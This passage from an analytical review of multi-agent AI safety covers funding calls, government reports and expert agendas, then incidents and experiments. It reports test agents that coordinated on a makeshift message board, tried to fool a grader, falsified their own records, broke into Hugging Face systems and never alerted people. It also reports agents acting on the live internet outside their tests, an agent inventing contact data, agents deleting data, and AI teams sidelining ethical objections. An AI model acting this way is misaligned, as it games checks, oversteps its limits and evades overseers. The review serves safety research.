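The programme has three tracks. One is the Arena, a competition between agents. Another funds open-source tools, such as agents that can negotiate terms or choose a suitable security protocol. The third funds theory, including attempts to prove mathematically that an agent is secure. An earlier version of the thesis made game theory a main subject of the third track, but Obadia and Greco moved it to an appendix in February 2026.

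ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) sets out the terms, which differ from those of the joint call in several ways.

| | Joint call | Scaling Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Up to $10 million | £49.8 million |
| Main question | How do groups of agents with different owners behave, and how can people keep them safe? | How can agents that don't trust each other make secure agreements? |
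| Main products | Testbeds, measurements, stress tests, oversight methods | Open-source tools, a competition, security theory |
| Size of grants | Up to $1 million | £100,000 to £3 million |
| Length of projects | 1 to 2 years | 3 to 18 months |
| Companies | May take part but not lead | May apply |

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven projects in the tools track. The best documented is the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), which announced a £2.4 million grant in November 2026. Martin Kleppmann of the University of Cambridge and Martin Pompéry of the SINE Foundation lead it. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes a manufacturer's agent looking for a new supplier. A supplier's agent replies that its parts meet the specification, its carbon footprint is low and its finances are sound. The records that would prove this are confidential, and human auditors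 are too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate with many firms. CCTI wants the supplier's agent to prove such claims without revealing the records. So far, its researchers only hypothesise that this will lead agents to agreements they couldn't otherwise reach.

A proof of this kind can guarantee that someone calculated a carbon footprint correctly from the data, but not that the sensor at the factory was accurate. CCTI therefore also works on ways to tie data to their source. Two other projects deal with the physical world, one at Cambridge that embeds watermarks in robots' movements and one at the company Matta that provides data from automated manufacturing.

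Three more projects concern the protocols that agents follow. A team at the University of Edinburgh is building an agent that reasons about the security of new protocols, and the RDI Foundation is developing and testing agents that can analyse and verify cryptographic protocols. Samuele Marro's project, Dovetail, automates the design of rules for interaction. *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an earlier project for ARIA, in which Marro and two colleagues studied negotiation and contract enforcement between agents that don't trust each other. The seventh project is HAMMER, from Multiscalar Intelligence. In the theory track, one team is investigating whether developers can build confidentiality into AI itself, and another is studying models that learn to give a checkable proof with each answer.

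Judging by ARIA's descriptions, none of these nine teams mainly studies how large populations of agents behave. Most are building or studying tools that help one agent deal safely with another. The joint call's infrastructure cluster covers some of the same ground, but there the funders mainly want to know what happens when many agents use such tools at once. The difference matters because a tool can work perfectly and still make a group of agents more dangerous. Obadia and Greco themselves warn that agents with knowledge of cryptography may use it to collude against people.

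The Arena most resembles the testbeds of the joint call. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page on the competition, agents will run organisations in a small economy at a physical site in the UK, where they will trade, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while others will win rewards for exposing weaknesses. ARIA has set aside an initial £8 million for prizes. According to its *Scaling Trust* funding page, ARIA first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026. It now expects to open it in early 2027.

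ARIA plans to score each agent mainly on how well it does its task and follows its security rules, such as a ban on leaking data. These scores could miss a failure of the whole economy. Suppose two sellers' agents learn to keep their prices high. Both make a good profit and neither leaks anything, so both score well while their customers overpay. Researchers might still discover this in the Arena's records, which would come from real agents with different owners and real goods to sell. But they might find it hard to repeat the experiment, because competitors may keep their agents secret during a season, and ARIA requires them to publish an agent only if it wins and they claim prize money for it.

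## Research gaps named by governments and international panels

The joint call leaves out systems that one party can govern, but the Australian report of August 2026 covers them too. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources paid Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to write it. In it, Reid and colleagues look for gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary alliances can close, so that officials can judge where to step in, but they don't recommend policies.

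They argue that these gaps are a matter of AI safety as well as a business problem, and cite the second International AI Safety Report in support. By their account, the report greatly expanded its treatment of agents and found that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent fails, and that interactions between agents add further risks. Someone who gets bad travel advice from a chatbot can ignore it, but an agent may already have bought the ticket. If other agents have booked a hotel and a car for the same trip, there is more to undo.

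The International AI Safety Report also describes an "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early against a new risk may prove useless, while waiting for clear evidence may mean acting too late. The dilemma is especially difficult for risks from groups of agents, because companies keep much of the evidence to themselves.

### A booking agent in three settings

Reid and colleagues sort systems into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Several of their examples involve booking agents, and one company's agent could fall into all three tiers.

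Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks the company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney and a hotel near the venue. The chatbot sends a booking agent a request that is accurate but omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. The company can fix this by itself by making the chatbot fill in a form, so that the booking agent stops and asks if the airport field is empty.

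Now suppose the company joins a booking platform where hotels have their own agents. This is *federated governance*, in which each organisation governs its own agents but accepts shared rules. A form is no longer enough, because two organisations can use the same field to mean different things. If the company's agent takes a cancellation deadline of 1 June to mean the end of that day, and the hotel's agent takes it to mean the start, a cancellation at noon may cost the company the full price. The company can't change how the hotel's agent reads the field, but the platform's operator can define the term for everyone and add a cooling-off period before a booking becomes final.

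In an *open environment*, the agent searches the open web for a room and deals with agents that neither it nor the company has encountered before. Nobody defines the terms, vouches for the hotel or settles disputes, and the hotel may not exist. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat each of these agents as a possible attacker, because a dishonest agent can behave well until the stakes are high enough to make cheating worthwhile. A company can reduce the danger by limiting what its agent is allowed to do, but this makes the agent less useful.

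An agent's test results can also become unreliable after deployment, even if the agent never changes. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a handful of other agents. Six months later, it competes with dozens of agents for scarce reservations, and the others have changed their strategies.

### Gaps inside one organisation

Even a company that governs all its agents lacks good ways to test them together. One reason is the number of possible groups of agents, which is also a problem for the testbeds in the joint call. Another is that it's hard to say what belongs to the system. If the booking agent can find a new airline's website and start using it, the company is running a system it never tested. The agents also adapt to one another, so their behaviour during a test may change afterwards.

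Companies often use language models to judge the results, but these models may share the blind spots of the agents they judge. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked at random from three wrong answers. Reid and colleagues call on researchers and standards bodies in general to develop new standards and methods for testing whole systems. The main obstacles are technical difficulty and cost.

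Approval procedures inside companies are a less obvious gap. A conventional risk assessment lists everything a new system will do, but nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent. The assessors then refuse to approve it, or the company restricts it to a narrow procedure they can assess. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead submit each plan for approval, or earn more freedom over time, like an apprentice.

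Reviewing every plan an agent makes can take too long. If an agent makes 200 plans a day and a reviewer needs five minutes for each, the reviews take nearly 17 hours. Treating an agent like an apprentice is also a problem because, as Reid and colleagues concede, nobody can punish an agent or hold it to account. Companies would have to change their own procedures, and nobody has yet worked out what a sound replacement would look like.

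Supervisors also need to be able to read what agents write while they reason, and a company that buys its agents has little say in this. Today's models reason in human language largely because they learned from human text. Training them for better performance may push them towards something more compact that people can't follow. This has already begun to happen. Reid and colleagues cite the documentation for Anthropic's Fable 5, which discusses the model's tendency to produce unreadable reasoning after such training. Keeping reasoning readable poses the same incentive problem as keeping messages readable, so the companies that train models and those that build agents from them would have to act together. In open environments, nobody is responsible for keeping reasoning readable.

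The last gap at this tier is in the evidence, because public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor include a failure only after it has become public. Companies keep less visible failures private to protect their reputations, so the best-known cases are dramatic. Reid and colleagues mention an agent that deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director and another that deleted a company's live database. Both cases involved an agent acting alone, so they provide little evidence about groups of agents.

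A case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, shows what may be missing. In mid-2025, four of its agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

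Inside a company, the same failure would have wasted some time, and outsiders probably wouldn't have heard about it. They know about this one because the experiment is public. Reid and colleagues don't name anyone who should collect such cases across the economy, but they suggest that organisations with shared rules could make it compulsory to report them to one another.

### Gaps between organisations

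Even when organisations agree on rules, their agents may be unable to use the same systems. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each offer tools for building agents, and if these follow different standards, an agent built with one may be unable to prove its identity to an agent built with another. A company can also become dependent on a single supplier's identity system. Someone would have to build a layer that connects these systems, but Reid and colleagues find that no institution is clearly responsible for it.

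They also want shared arenas where independent organisations can enter their agents and watch them interact over long periods. A company can test its booking agent against hotel agents it builds itself, but these will bargain in the ways its engineers thought of. A real hotel has an incentive to find tricks the engineers missed. Collusion and deception may not appear until the agents serve owners with different interests.

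No organisation can build a realistic testbed alone, because it lacks access to its rivals' agents. This gap is more likely to be filled than most, since ARIA has set aside money for its Arena and the joint call offers funding for other testbeds. But funding alone may not overcome companies' reluctance to show their agents to rivals.

### Gaps that belong to nobody

In open environments, many of the necessary parts already exist, and the main thing missing is someone to put them together. More research funding alone won't fix that.

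Identity is the clearest case. Engineers already have standards for digital credentials, which are cryptographically signed statements that anyone can check. But a valid signature is of little use if nobody trusts the issuer. Websites once had a similar problem because they needed certificates to offer encrypted connections. A non-profit service called Let's Encrypt issued them automatically and for free, and its use became nearly universal.

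No shared service issues credentials to AI agents. A commercial platform can issue them to its own agents but has no incentive to do so for anyone else's, and people who run agents on their own computers have nowhere to get them. Reid and colleagues think a government-funded standards body may be the best candidate to provide this service, but none has taken on the role.

Payment companies have solved part of the problem inside their own networks. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase on a cardholder's behalf. This works because Mastercard sets the rules for everyone in its network. The gap remains for agents that interact outside such networks.

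The joint call's infrastructure cluster includes the problem of withdrawing a credential, for example after a theft. Without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check the credential that it has been withdrawn. Current decentralised systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which suits agents with short tasks. An agent that runs for 30 days on one-hour credentials has to renew them 720 times, and a failed renewal may stop its work. Credentials that last 24 hours need fewer renewals, but a thief can use a stolen one for up to a day.

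Reputation also depends on identity, because an agent can otherwise invent customers who praise it. Suppose 5 of a dishonest hotel's 20 genuine reviews are good, giving it a rating of 25 per cent. If its agent creates 100 false identities and each leaves a good review, the rating rises to 87.5 per cent (105 out of 120). A system that traced all 100 identities to the hotel's owner could ignore their reviews, returning the rating to 25 per cent. But tracing them reliably usually means checking documents or phone numbers, which is hard to do for millions of agents.

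Honest agents can also distort a reputation. Reid and colleagues report that language models tend to overweight praise when they pass on opinions about others. If 60 customers praise a hotel and 40 complain, and the agents pass on all the praise but only half the complaints, the hotel seems to satisfy 75 per cent of its customers. Designers would therefore have to reward agents for reporting bad experiences. Reid and colleagues knew of no working system that both did this and resisted false identities. Building one would require an agreement between platforms that no single operator has the authority to impose.

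A failure that spreads across platforms is even harder to stop. Suppose an attacker tampers with a popular tool for comparing hotel prices so it secretly copies customers' data. The operator of one tool directory removes it, but two other directories still list it, and thousands of agents have already installed it. Human review may not catch such a tool early, because agents now write many of the tools. Britain's AI Security Institute found that 6 per cent of the servers offering tools to agents showed signs of AI authorship in early 2025, and 62 per cent did a year later.

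The individual steps of a response are familiar. Stock exchanges pause trading, software directories withdraw faulty versions, and security teams warn one another. But operators of AI agents have no forum in which to plan a joint halt, and no standards body has brought them together. Reid and colleagues also find it unclear what legal protection operators would have. An operator that stops thousands of bookings because of a false alarm might have to pay for them. A standards body that brought operators together would also have to address a problem Critch and Krueger raised in 2020, that shutting down many agents at once can itself do harm.

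Tomašev and colleagues proposed finding dangerous groups of agents by mapping which agents work together. A platform's operator could draw that map, but in an open environment nobody sees all the traffic. Voluntary monitoring would leave large gaps. If a random 30 per cent of agents took part, both parties would be participants in only 9 per cent of dealings between two agents, and neither would be in 49 per cent. Actual coverage would probably be worse, because the owners of badly behaved agents have the least reason to join. Methods that work with such partial information are at an early stage, and nobody has decided what kind of institution would run them.

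Like Dafoe and colleagues in 2020, Reid and colleagues argue for building shared systems early, before they become expensive or impossible to add. They also say that nobody has seen agents take over or reshape their own infrastructure on a large scale, and that much of their discussion of this tier is about what might happen. A government that acts early could therefore pay for an identity system that suits the agents of 2026 and find that later ones need something different. The risk is lower for small steps that are easy to reverse, such as bringing the operators together to plan a joint halt.

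### What experts in Singapore agreed on

In May 2026, Singapore hosted a meeting to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of leading AI companies and government safety institutes. They limited their list of priorities to technical research on general-purpose AI and included groups of agents in several parts of it.

The Singapore experts found that developers don't currently train language-model agents to deal with competitors or opponents. No one has yet adapted the methods that make simpler agents cooperate for use with language models. Hammond and colleagues had already noted this gap in February 2025, so there had been little visible progress in more than a year. The experts warned that group failures often appear unexpectedly and are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, so they asked for a mixture of theory, simulation,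 deliberate attacks and field observation.

For agents already active on the web, they prioritized identifiers, reputation systems and finding the points where people can intervene effectively. One suggestion was to monitor the companies that supply the agents' computing power. This is appealing because an agent still needs computing power even if it changes its name.

The experts saw the strongest agreement on identity, where developers are increasingly adopting credentials made for agents. This is compatible with the more pessimistic Australian view, because developers can agree on a form of credential and still lack an issuer that everyone trusts. Compliance is also uneven, and some popular agents ignore the files that websites use to mark content off limits to automated programs. The experts considered the tools for detecting and correcting harm less mature, because most work only inside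 one system.

They also published guidance on managing the risks of agents, based on ten principles. One is *multi-agent stability*, a system's ability to withstand failures that arise when agents interact, such as feedback loops and errors that spread. Under the guidance, developers should set rules for how agents delegate and share information, and work out how errors could spread. Organisations that use the agents should test them together, even if each agent has passed its own tests. Testing separate deployments that rely on the same models or tools would require several parties to cooperate.

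The experts judged this principle among the newest in agent governance and said that practices for multi-agent systems were still a subject of research. They considered some of the other principles better established and easier to put into practice.

Most of the concrete measures they found apply inside one company's system. Anthropic, for example, limits how many agents can run at once in a session and how many levels deep they can delegate work. These limits matter because the number of agents can grow quickly with each level. If every agent can start five others, two levels of delegation produce 31 agents in total and five levels produce 3,906. Tencent gives each agent its own operating-system kernel so that a failure in one doesn't spread to others on the same machine. These measures are sensible, but they depend on one operator controlling the machines or the software, so they offer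 little protection against a stranger's agent on the open web.

The contributors did not all agree on how to rank the research they listed. The list is good evidence that experts in many countries consider multi-agent work important, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend on that work compared with, say, defences against biological attacks.

### Five areas for action

Forty experts discussed how to govern groups of agents at a workshop in Paris in 2026, which the Cooperative AI Foundation held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, published that September, summarises the resulting proposals in five areas:

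- **Identify:** create standard identifiers for agents and registries of models, so that people can trace who is responsible.
- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they fight, collude or give in to manipulation.
- **Monitor:** watch agents continuously and contain failures automatically, at the speed at which the agents act.
- **Report:** set up ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
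- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

The reporting proposal goes further than the public databases that Reid and colleagues criticise, because it would include failures that have not yet done much damage. The Singapore experts also want shared reporting, and compare it to how competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data.

Incentives are the main addition to the Australian list, since Reid and colleagues left policy to others. Purchasing standards may be the quickest to introduce. As a customer, a government buying a booking agent for its own staff could require the supplier to give the agent a traceable identity and to report failures. Liability is more complicated because it can discourage reporting. A company that describes a near miss in detail may be supplying evidence for a later lawsuit, so a reporting scheme might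 have to protect those who report.

The workshop left open who should carry out the five actions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) announced a seminar for 10 September on who is best placed to carry out each one and how governments, industry, civil society and researchers could divide the responsibility.

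## Incidents of 2025 and 2026 in which groups of agents caused harm

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the intruder was a large group of its own agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet while taking a test. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation.

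### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack on a target program. The agent proves its success by retrieving a secret text called a flag, and it may use only the flaw it was given. ExploitGym's creators say this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, some with large enough budgets to work for days.

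In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning to reconstruct what happened next. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a safety organisation. On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in an internal service that other agents also used. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

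The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym, and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. They spent days trying to fool this grader, although OpenAI had set up no such check.

The agents organised this work among themselves. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might show the rest how the grading worked.

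The attack grew out of the same search, as agents hoped to find records on Hugging Face that would show how the grader worked. On 11 July, one of them found a way in, and hundreds dropped what they were doing to join. About 700 eventually took part. According to OpenAI, they gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

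To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that did so in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. By this classification, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted task solutions or other agents' records, 25 had an assignment or a share of divided work, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Wijk and colleagues infer that most agents wanted to understand the grader more than to steal answers, whereas OpenAI's account emphasises the answers. The classification is rough, since nobody checked it in detail and the two motives are hard to tell apart, but agents with either motive were trying to pass the test.

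Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. None alerted a person, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

### Test conditions and gaps in the evidence

To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. OpenAI disclosed in July that all the models involved also had a reduced tendency to refuse such work. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other things, and never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. In later tests, OpenAI found that its normal product software and instructions could make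 agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how often customers' agents would do this, but much better evidence of the danger of testing powerful models without those protections, as laboratories do to measure what the models can do.

Accounts of the monitoring differ. William Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) that OpenAI disabled it intentionally. The DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* also reports that OpenAI had switched off monitoring meant to catch agents acting outside their sandbox. In its August report, OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on coding work inside the company, and estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

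But a security tool did flag unusual activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using an earlier message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July. The agents had a new board the next day. The people in charge of incident response had not understood that agents were coordinating, so better monitoring alone might not have been enough.

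OpenAI chose the period that the outside investigation covered, agreed with the investigators on seven questions, and could redact non-public information from the report. The three investigators had six days on site and could not run the main model. They took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some drafting decisions. The main counts seem fairly solid, because the investigators could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that wrote them, but their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

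### Agents that coordinated between test runs

Less than two weeks after the attack, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lost control of some agents in one of its own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. The test ran from 25 to 28 July and consisted of 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), reports 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that the 19 cases came from ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the cases and GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

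According to Anderson, instances of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. This matters for testing as well as security, because if an agent can use what another run left behind, the 122 attempts are not independent measurements, and one agent's discovery may change the results of later runs. The case also makes it harder to blame the Hugging Face attack on something peculiar to OpenAI's models, although far less is public about how the Mythos 5 agents worked together.

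In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used a team of Claude agents in an espionage campaign, a case in which people intended the harm.

### Which warnings came true

The Hugging Face attack was the kind of collusion Hammond and colleagues and Schroeder de Witt had warned about, because the agents cooperated against both their principal and an outside company. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, one of the attacks on oversight that Schroeder de Witt lists. Messages that look innocent but carry a second meaning, another danger, played no visible part. The agents wrote in abbreviated English that investigators could read, though often only with a lot of context. The coordination continued because people overlooked or misjudged it, and nobody yet knows whether monitors would miss a group trying to hide from them.

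Hammond and colleagues had called their discussion of collective agency speculative, but the attack is now a good example of a collective capability. Some of the agents' experiments could succeed only if an agent ended its own run and left behind a program to report what happened next. A lone agent could not have learned the result, since it would no longer be running when the report arrived. The attack is a poor example of a collective goal, however, because each agent was already trying to pass the test.

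The agents also built some infrastructure of their own. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted in another's name, agents began to sign messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys that day, and together they sent 429 signed messages. Reid and colleagues wrote in August that nobody had seen agents take over or reshape their infrastructure on a large scale. The signing was a small step in that direction, and it solved a problem that people have not yet solved for agents on the open web.

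Most warnings about multi-principal systems remain untested. OpenAI ran all the agents in the Hugging Face attack, so the case has little bearing on Clifton's bargaining failures or on the many-to-many problems of Critch and Krueger. It also doesn't test the patchwork hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model. Reid and colleagues would call this singular governance, the setting that should be easiest to control. Although OpenAI could read every record and stop every agent, it took 12 days to connect the new message board with an attack on another company. A group of agents with many owners would presumably be harder to catch.

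### Anderson's four lessons

Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws four lessons from these incidents, one of which is that agents that are safe individually are often unsafe as a group. The attack supports part of this, because the group could do things its members could not, but the individual agents were not safe to begin with. Anderson acknowledges that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. A good test of a single agent, given an impossible task and several days, might have revealed that tendency, but not what 1,200 such agents would do together.

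Another lesson is that agents' failures can be correlated. Hundreds of these agents misbehaved together, although they were only trying to pass a test and misbehaved only in one particular situation. Many accounts of catastrophic risk instead feature an AI system that secretly pursues the same bad goal everywhere. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong in any given week. If the failures are independent, about ten agents go wrong each week, and 100 almost never do so at once. If all the agents react to the same trigger, none go wrong in 99 weeks out of 100, and all 1,000 go wrong in the remaining week. Both cases average ten failures a week, but a company that can handle ten bad agents may be unable to handle 1,000 at once.

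Anderson concludes that monitors should run on different models from the agents they watch, ideally from another family. The investigation itself seems to support this. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. One of its analyses described a plainly malicious and deceptive action without making clear that it was malicious or deceptive.

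Anderson's most speculative lesson is that rogue groups will tend towards more ambitious goals than their members started with. Agents with ambitious goals need more help, so they are more likely to form groups. Within a group, ambitious goals may spread better because the agents that hold them seek more influence. If companies shut groups down, the most persistent ones survive.

The evidence for this is thin. The agents' methods escalated from asking for help to breaking into a company, but their goal stayed the same, as Anderson concedes. The agents that looked for help had harder tasks, which doesn't mean they had more ambitious goals. A new board appeared after OpenAI erased the old one, but a group could be very hard to get rid of even if its only goal were a passing grade.

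The last lesson is that training against one kind of failure may cause another. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool, and believes this also taught them to collaborate through unofficial channels. Training agents to compete might make them harder to recruit, but Anderson cites a business simulation in which Claude models trained to resist hostile agents lied and formed cartels. The trade-off is plausible, but OpenAI's explanation rests on a review of past training, in which serious unauthorised communication rose sharply during one run. That is consistent with its explanation but doesn't show that the tool caused the rise. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the tool and one without, and compare how likely each is to join an unofficial board.

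### Did the group change its members?

The board may have made agents behave worse, or it may only have brought together agents that were already misbehaving. In the first case, developers could prevent much of the harm by keeping agents apart, but in the second, separating them would still leave a large number of agents that each looked for a way to cheat alone.

There is strong evidence that the board attracted some agents more than others. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, which made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part. Since nearly all the agents were copies of one model, the board must have attracted those with an impossible task and plenty of time to look for a way round it, rather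 than those of unusually bad character.

Once agents reached the board, what they did evidently depended on what the others there were doing. Wijk and colleagues studied 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20 per cent were involved at first, and more than 90 per cent joined once one agent had shown that a break-in would work. Agents that discovered the board during the attack also joined very quickly, while those that came earlier had spent their time on other ways to cheat.

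Selection probably explains which agents were on the board, and influence explains much of why they attacked Hugging Face in particular. The board influenced agents partly by giving them a working method, which they might have used without any encouragement. It also influenced them socially, and some cited their peers as a reason to carry on. The group could also restrain its members. When one agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, the agent that had found the way into Hugging Face vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed.

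The investigators' data cannot show how much the board mattered, because they include only agents that used it. Measuring its effect would require a comparison with agents that had the same impossible tasks and the same budgets but never found the board. The more of those agents that tried to break into outside systems on their own, the less difference the board made. OpenAI could look for such agents in its records. The comparison would still be imperfect, since the agents that found the board may have been the ones that searched hardest.

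An experiment could avoid that problem by randomly assigning copies of one model to four groups and giving them all the same impossible tasks in a sealed imitation of the internet. The first group would have no board. The second would find a board with technical tips, the third would also see signs that many peers were using the tips, and the fourth would also see a few peers object. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the tips, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of seeing peers use them. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether a few objections can stop an attack.

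OpenAI has locked away the main model, even from its own researchers, so such an experiment would need either a substitute or an exception from OpenAI. One reason to make an exception is that training may have made the July agents ready to join a group before they met one. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May, and OpenAI says that training reinforced such behaviour. Comparing versions of the model from before and after May could test whether training had this effect. In July, METR called for investigations into how training and deployment give rise to such motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but the role of training was outside the scope that Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI.

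## Experiments that have begun to answer the agendas' questions

In two studies from 2026, researchers gave the same job to a single agent and to a team built on the same model, to see whether the results differed. The records of the Hugging Face attack don't allow this kind of comparison.

### Teams that take less care than one agent

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, made this comparison on 12 tasks that set profit against ethics. In two of the tasks, agents wrote software. In the other ten, they played the staff of a consulting firm and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these ten on real cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One, about a regional bank that wants higher profits, is based on a lender that had paid $355 million over discriminatory lending.

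Proposals from teams built on Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than those from single agents on business goals but lower on ethics. A language model graded the proposals, and single agents led by 2.92 points on its seven-point ethics scale. Some of this lead came from refusals, which earned a perfect ethics score and were more common among single agents, but the lead was still 2.27 points without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also found the teams' work less ethical. The gap in their ratings was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for the language model. The gap therefore seems real, though the language model may have overstated it.

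The transcripts suggest how this happens. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow roles, such as making financial projections, did their assigned work. Some of the agents with narrow roles ignored colleagues who objected and then left them out of later emails. A team can continue a project after one member refuses, whereas a project run by a single agent ends if that agent refuses.

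When Shen and colleagues switched to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in consulting shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1. It also nearly vanished in one of the two software tasks, but not the other. This gave some hope that better training of individual models would solve much of the problem.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a group that overlaps with the first, makes that harder to believe. The study tested five Claude models on versions of the two software tasks. In one task, the agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents are told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

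Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 have sepsis. The budget covers treatment for only 14 patients, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95 per cent costs $1,445 per patient on average. The agents therefore have to choose between staying within budget and treating 95 per cent of the patients with sepsis.

In the basic team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases that teams caught was 59 percentage points lower than for single agents, a difference of 16 or 17 patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1, and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the other task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation but attracts many views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

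So the sepsis gap, which had almost closed with Opus 4.5, was large again in its successors. The studies organised their teams differently, which may explain part of the contrast. Programmers in the earlier study had to approve one another's work, but Srinivasan and colleagues added several kinds of review and found that none reliably helped. Evidently, a developer can't predict a team's behaviour from the model's capability or from the team's performance on another task.

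### Who is responsible for the whole

Bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, partly because each can assume that someone else will act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and Srinivasan and colleagues looked for it in their teams. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Some agents noticed the harm but did not address it because it was outside their assigned part.

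Averaged across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Once the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points. But the model that read the transcripts had already been given the number of cases each program missed, which may have made it more likely to find carelessness in the bad runs. It had to quote evidence for each judgement, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

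Better evidence comes from changing who is responsible for safety. When the manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program and let it change any file, this helped with most models. It worked most reliably when the manager also wrote a document on safety requirements before dividing up the work. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible did not reliably help. Neither did a group chat, although it brought some improvement with the two most capable models.

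A company can adopt this remedy right away because it only requires a change in instructions. It is much less useful in a multi-principal system, where no one can appoint a safety lead with permission to change other people's agents.

### Rules that a group breaks together

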